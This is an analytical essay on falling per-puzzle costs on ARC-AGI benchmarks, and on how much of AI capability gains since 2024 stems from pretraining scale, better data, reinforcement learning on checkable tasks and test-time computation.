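ARC Prize treats a score as incomplete without its cost, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that intelligence also means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". If high scores had stayed as expensive as o3's, it would be reasonable to attribute them mainly to heavy computing.

The cost of solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell quickly. In December 2024, the o3 preview scored 75.7% at about $27 per puzzle. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, gives 75% for Gemini 3 Pro at $0.49 per puzzle. That is about one fifty-fifth of o3's cost less than a year later, and one tenth of the $5 that ARC Prize could pay a person. The post uses the older estimate of $200 for o3, which would make the drop about 400-fold. Part of the drop could come from models having seen more ARC puzzles in training, since familiar puzzles take less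 search.

The games still cost more for AI systems to play than for people. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. That is about $13 per game before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, which would be $139 per game if it had covered all 135 games in the benchmark. The semi-private set contains only some of those games, so the actual cost per game was higher. Astra therefore cost at least ten times as much per game as a person before bonuses, although it used about half as many actions.

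ARC Prize also calculated that the energy used by a tester's brain cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Humans have an enormous advantage by that measure, but it excludes the food, education and years of experience that made the person able to play. The price of a model's run also excludes most of what it took to train the model.

Whether people learn more efficiently than AI systems depends on the measure. AI systems now take no more actions than people in these games, but they still use more money and energy. They may also need more prior training, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

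### What Chollet and ARC Prize concluded

In the spring of 2026, before the jump in scores, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize kept to that position in its September analysis, which Chollet reviewed before publication. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" and said it had met the benchmark's main challenge of working out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and achieving a goal there without instructions.

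Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation wrote in a statement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, and he praised how efficiently it learned. The foundation did not call Astra an AGI. TNW reported that Mike Knoop, the foundation's co-founder, thought the evidence for that was lacking.

ARC Prize's reason is that the games are much simpler than the world. They have fixed rules, no chance events and a definite goal, which the player has to discover. Many human problems have no such goal. The foundation had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It is now considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and the ability to improve themselves.

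In 2024 Chollet proposed a different criterion for AGI, which is that nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 both consisted of such tasks at launch. AI scores passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 after about 16 months, and on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months with the Provider Adapter. A perfect score doesn't mean a model is reliable in everyday use. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported users' complaints about failures in the same week that GPT-6.2 reached 100%.

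## How much of the gains since 2024 came from data and parameters

Between GPT-4 and the models that passed ARC-AGI in 2026, developers changed several things at once. They trained some models with more parameters on more text, improved their data and training methods, and added reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. They also let models use more computation on each answer. The fast progress supports the argument for scaling data and parameters only to the extent that larger pretraining runs caused it.

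### The speed-up in 2024

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to ordinary models and to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The best ordinary models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, while the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024.

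These points have no natural size. *General capability*, a critique of such scales, compares them to IQ points, whose spacing depends on modelling assumptions. So the change from 6 to 14 doesn't mean that models' usefulness grew 2.3 times as fast.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the speed-up in four measures by fitting growth curves to earlier results and checking how well they predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on the index, on a set of mathematics tests, and on the length of task that models can complete half the time. It had not sped up on WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. This may be because developers hadn't trained models for those conditions, although WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

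The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. The timing alone isn't enough to determine the cause, because reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per answer all spread within the same few months.

### Larger pretraining runs

The developers of closed frontier models haven't published the training compute of their 2026 models, so outsiders can't measure how much each input contributed. Two earlier OpenAI models give some indication. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. It scored 137.6 on Epoch's index, compared with GPT-4's 126.2, and GPT-5 reached 150 less than six months later.

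Yet GPT-5 probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the stages that follow it. New reinforcement learning methods then made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks. It also leaves out experiments, which probably made GPT-5 more expensive to develop overall.

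GPT-4.5 did at least as well on benchmarks as its pretraining compute would predict, according to a trend that tmychow estimated from Meta's eight Llama 3 models. It still disappointed many people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. The larger run seems to have delivered the expected gain, but reinforcement learning offered a cheaper one at the time.

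For most of this period, developers scaled pretraining very little. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, tripling the compute for a model like Chinchilla lowers its loss by 0.04 nats per token, or about 2%. A nearly flat loss over those years would therefore be consistent with the scaling laws.

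In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that show something close to this. They give the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2, and of one unreleased model, on code the models hadn't trained on. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the same figures as evidence against a plateau. The two conclusions are compatible because most of the improvement in pretraining came in 2026.

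Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses on code. They scored 137.6 and 158.7 on Epoch's index, so the 21-point difference seems to have come from something other than better prediction of code. This is the best public evidence that recent gains don't depend on pretraining loss alone.

The figures have weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged having little held-out text, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a 10% higher loss per token, which could hide a real improvement. Even if the curve is right, it doesn't show whether the recent fall came from larger models, more text or better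 data.

### Better data and algorithms

Developers can also improve a model without using more compute. Researchers measure this progress by how much the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the estimates in February 2026, and his best guess was that it falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a much lower figure, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher one.

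| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10 times |
| MIRI | All training, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The estimates differ partly because of what each one includes. MIRI's tracks the model that reaches each level with the least training compute. A small model trained on a larger one's output can look extremely efficient this way, because the larger model's training compute usually isn't counted.

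Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce a tenfold gain each year. At that rate, they would have produced a millionfold gain in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar. He thinks most of the progress may have come from better data, such as filtered web pages and text written by other models.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by combining model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each year. Because the models had trained on different text, Patel and Han couldn't compare them by loss and used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year.

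Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3's training, so the results may not hold for much larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that algorithmic improvements from 2012 to 2023 made small-scale training less than 100 times more efficient, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the same period. Much of the gap arises because some improvements help more as compute grows. In one comparison, a Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

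This means that even someone with every laboratory's records couldn't give a single correct percentage for scaling's share of the gains. Suppose a developer switches from the older network to the Transformer and also increases compute 30-fold, between those two scales. Matching the result with the older network would take 780 times the original compute. The new design contributes a factor of 6.3, or 28% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, if the developer switches first, but a factor of 26, or 49%, if the developer adds compute first.

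More data and better data also have different implications for the compression argument. Better filtering can supply more learnable structure per token, which fits the argument well. But it can also make the training text more like the benchmark questions, in which case Chollet would say that developers had increased the model's skill but not its intelligence.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

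DeepSeek provides an unusually clean comparison, because it made its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained model behind V3. On Epoch's index, V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. That 6.6-point gain required no new pretraining and is more than the best ordinary models gained in a typical year. R1 also wrote much longer answers, so the gain combines the effects of reinforcement learning and extra computing at test time.

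Reinforcement learning has scaling laws of its own. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves:

pass rate = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Researchers usually fit pretraining loss with a power law instead.

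According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the pass rate typically levels off only late in training, after using far more compute than most researchers can afford. Some researchers therefore use a simpler law in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points to the pass rate. In the paper's experiments, this law and one that levels off both fitted the training results almost perfectly. The invented example below shows why, using a model that starts at a pass rate of 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and is halfway between the two after 1,000 hours of processor time.

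| Hours of processor time | S-shaped law | Equal gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 47% | 47% |
| 8,000 | 56% | 60% |
| 32,000 | 59% | 73% |

A developer who had reached 2,000 hours couldn't tell which law was right. In mathematics, the paper found predictions reliable up to about twice the compute already used. Predictions were less reliable in coding and planning.

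The ceiling in such a curve applies to one model and one kind of problem, and a developer can add new problems or start from a better model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that model size made the most difference in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. With a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, a larger model matched and then overtook one with 8 billion parameters. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore help each other, which is another reason their contributions can't simply be added together.

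Khatri and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. Their curves show how skill at these problems improves with training, but not how far that skill carries over to other work.

Reinforcement learning compute also can't keep growing faster than the rest of developers' compute. Epoch AI cited an estimate that it could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months, and developers could then expand it only as fast as their total budget. Epoch AI expected them to return to larger training runs at that point.

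### More computing at test time

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, which use more computing on each question. In Epoch AI's data, the Pro version scored less than half a point higher than the standard one for o3 and GPT-5, about 2 points higher for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and 3 points higher for GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, 3 points is less than three months of progress. The uncertainty in each score is about as large as these differences, so the apparent growth may be chance.

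This agrees with the o3 preview's results on ARC-AGI-1, where each doubling of compute added less than 2 percentage points. Giving more compute to a model that already reasons at length brings modest gains. Moving from direct answers to reasoning probably matters more, but developers usually train a model to reason when they first let it do so, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Some of the benefit may not require long answers. DeepSeek's March 2025 update to V3 raised its score to 137.1, closing 60% of the gap with R1, though the model still answered without a long chain of reasoning.

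### The dispute over a plateau

Ilya Sutskever, whose 2023 talk explained why compression should produce general ability, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". In remarks quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he explained that computing power keeps growing but the supply of data doesn't, because there is only one internet. The Decoder reported that he named agents, synthetic data and more computing at test time as possible ways forward.

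This claim is about the supply of text, which the compression argument doesn't assume to be endless. In the same article, Google's Oriol Vinyals said that each improvement from size now took exponentially more effort. A power law predicts strongly diminishing returns, so his remark isn't evidence of a plateau either.

Sutskever went further in a November 2025 interview that Patel published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He dated the age of scaling to roughly 2020 to 2025 and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main concern was that models generalize much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and said that a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. He also suspected that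 developers choose reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models score so well and still make basic mistakes.

The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) added a clarification from Sutskever two days after its first report on the interview. He expected scaling to keep producing improvements without stalling, but thought something important would still be missing. That is close to Chollet's position in 2024, though Chollet later made the stronger claim that pretraining has plateaued on true generalization.

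Researchers at AI companies have since reported that pretraining still brings gains. Besides Pachocki's figures, Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives results for four runs, each with roughly ten times the compute of the one before. Loss on private code fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte. The last drop was less than half the size of the one before it. Magic made these measurements itself, on text that others can't examine.

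The critic Gary Marcus argues the opposite in *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, citing a disappointing model from Meta and Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI had to be rebuilt. Both companies spent heavily on computing, but a large project can go wrong for many reasons, and neither case isolates the effect of scale. A fall in loss is better evidence about pretraining, but it can't refute Chollet's claim, which is about unfamiliar tasks, because OpenAI measured how well a model predicted code.

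### How the two accounts explain the shift

On the compression account, reinforcement learning supplies new data in the form of a checker's verdicts, and search at test time gets more out of what the model has already learned. But each pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit of information, and averages 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. An attempt may run to 10,000 tokens, and ordinary text of that length contains about 24,000 bits.

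Most of those 24,000 bits are noise, while the pass-or-fail result is directly relevant to the task. Still, so little information is unlikely to build a complicated skill from nothing. It more likely strengthens and combines abilities the model learned in pretraining, which would explain why larger models gain more from reinforcement learning. If so, data and parameters contributed to the gains since 2024 even where the pretraining loss hardly changed.

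On Chollet's account, pretraining stores programs, and search at test time provides the adaptation that pretraining lacked. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Drilling a model on thousands of similar problems adds to its priors, as pretraining does, but teaching it to test ideas and correct its mistakes improves its ability to learn. The gains are concentrated in mathematics and programming, and progress on WeirdML has not sped up, which suggests that drilling explains a good part of them.

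OpenAI could help distinguish between these accounts by testing the base models behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, without reasoning, on kinds of puzzle that neither could have seen in training. The two models' losses differ widely, and the compression account predicts that the one with the lower loss will do clearly better. Chollet's account predicts that both will do badly until they can search. GPT-4.5's score of 0% on ARC-AGI-2 favors Chollet's account, but its loss was well above GPT-6.2's.

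A further experiment would give both base models the same reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, then test them in fields the training didn't cover. If the model with the lower loss scored much higher, that would be evidence that pretraining still determines how much the later stages can achieve. If both improved greatly and scored about the same, the gains would have come mainly from learning how to reason. If neither improved much in those fields, the rise since 2024 would mostly reflect practice on tasks that computers can check.
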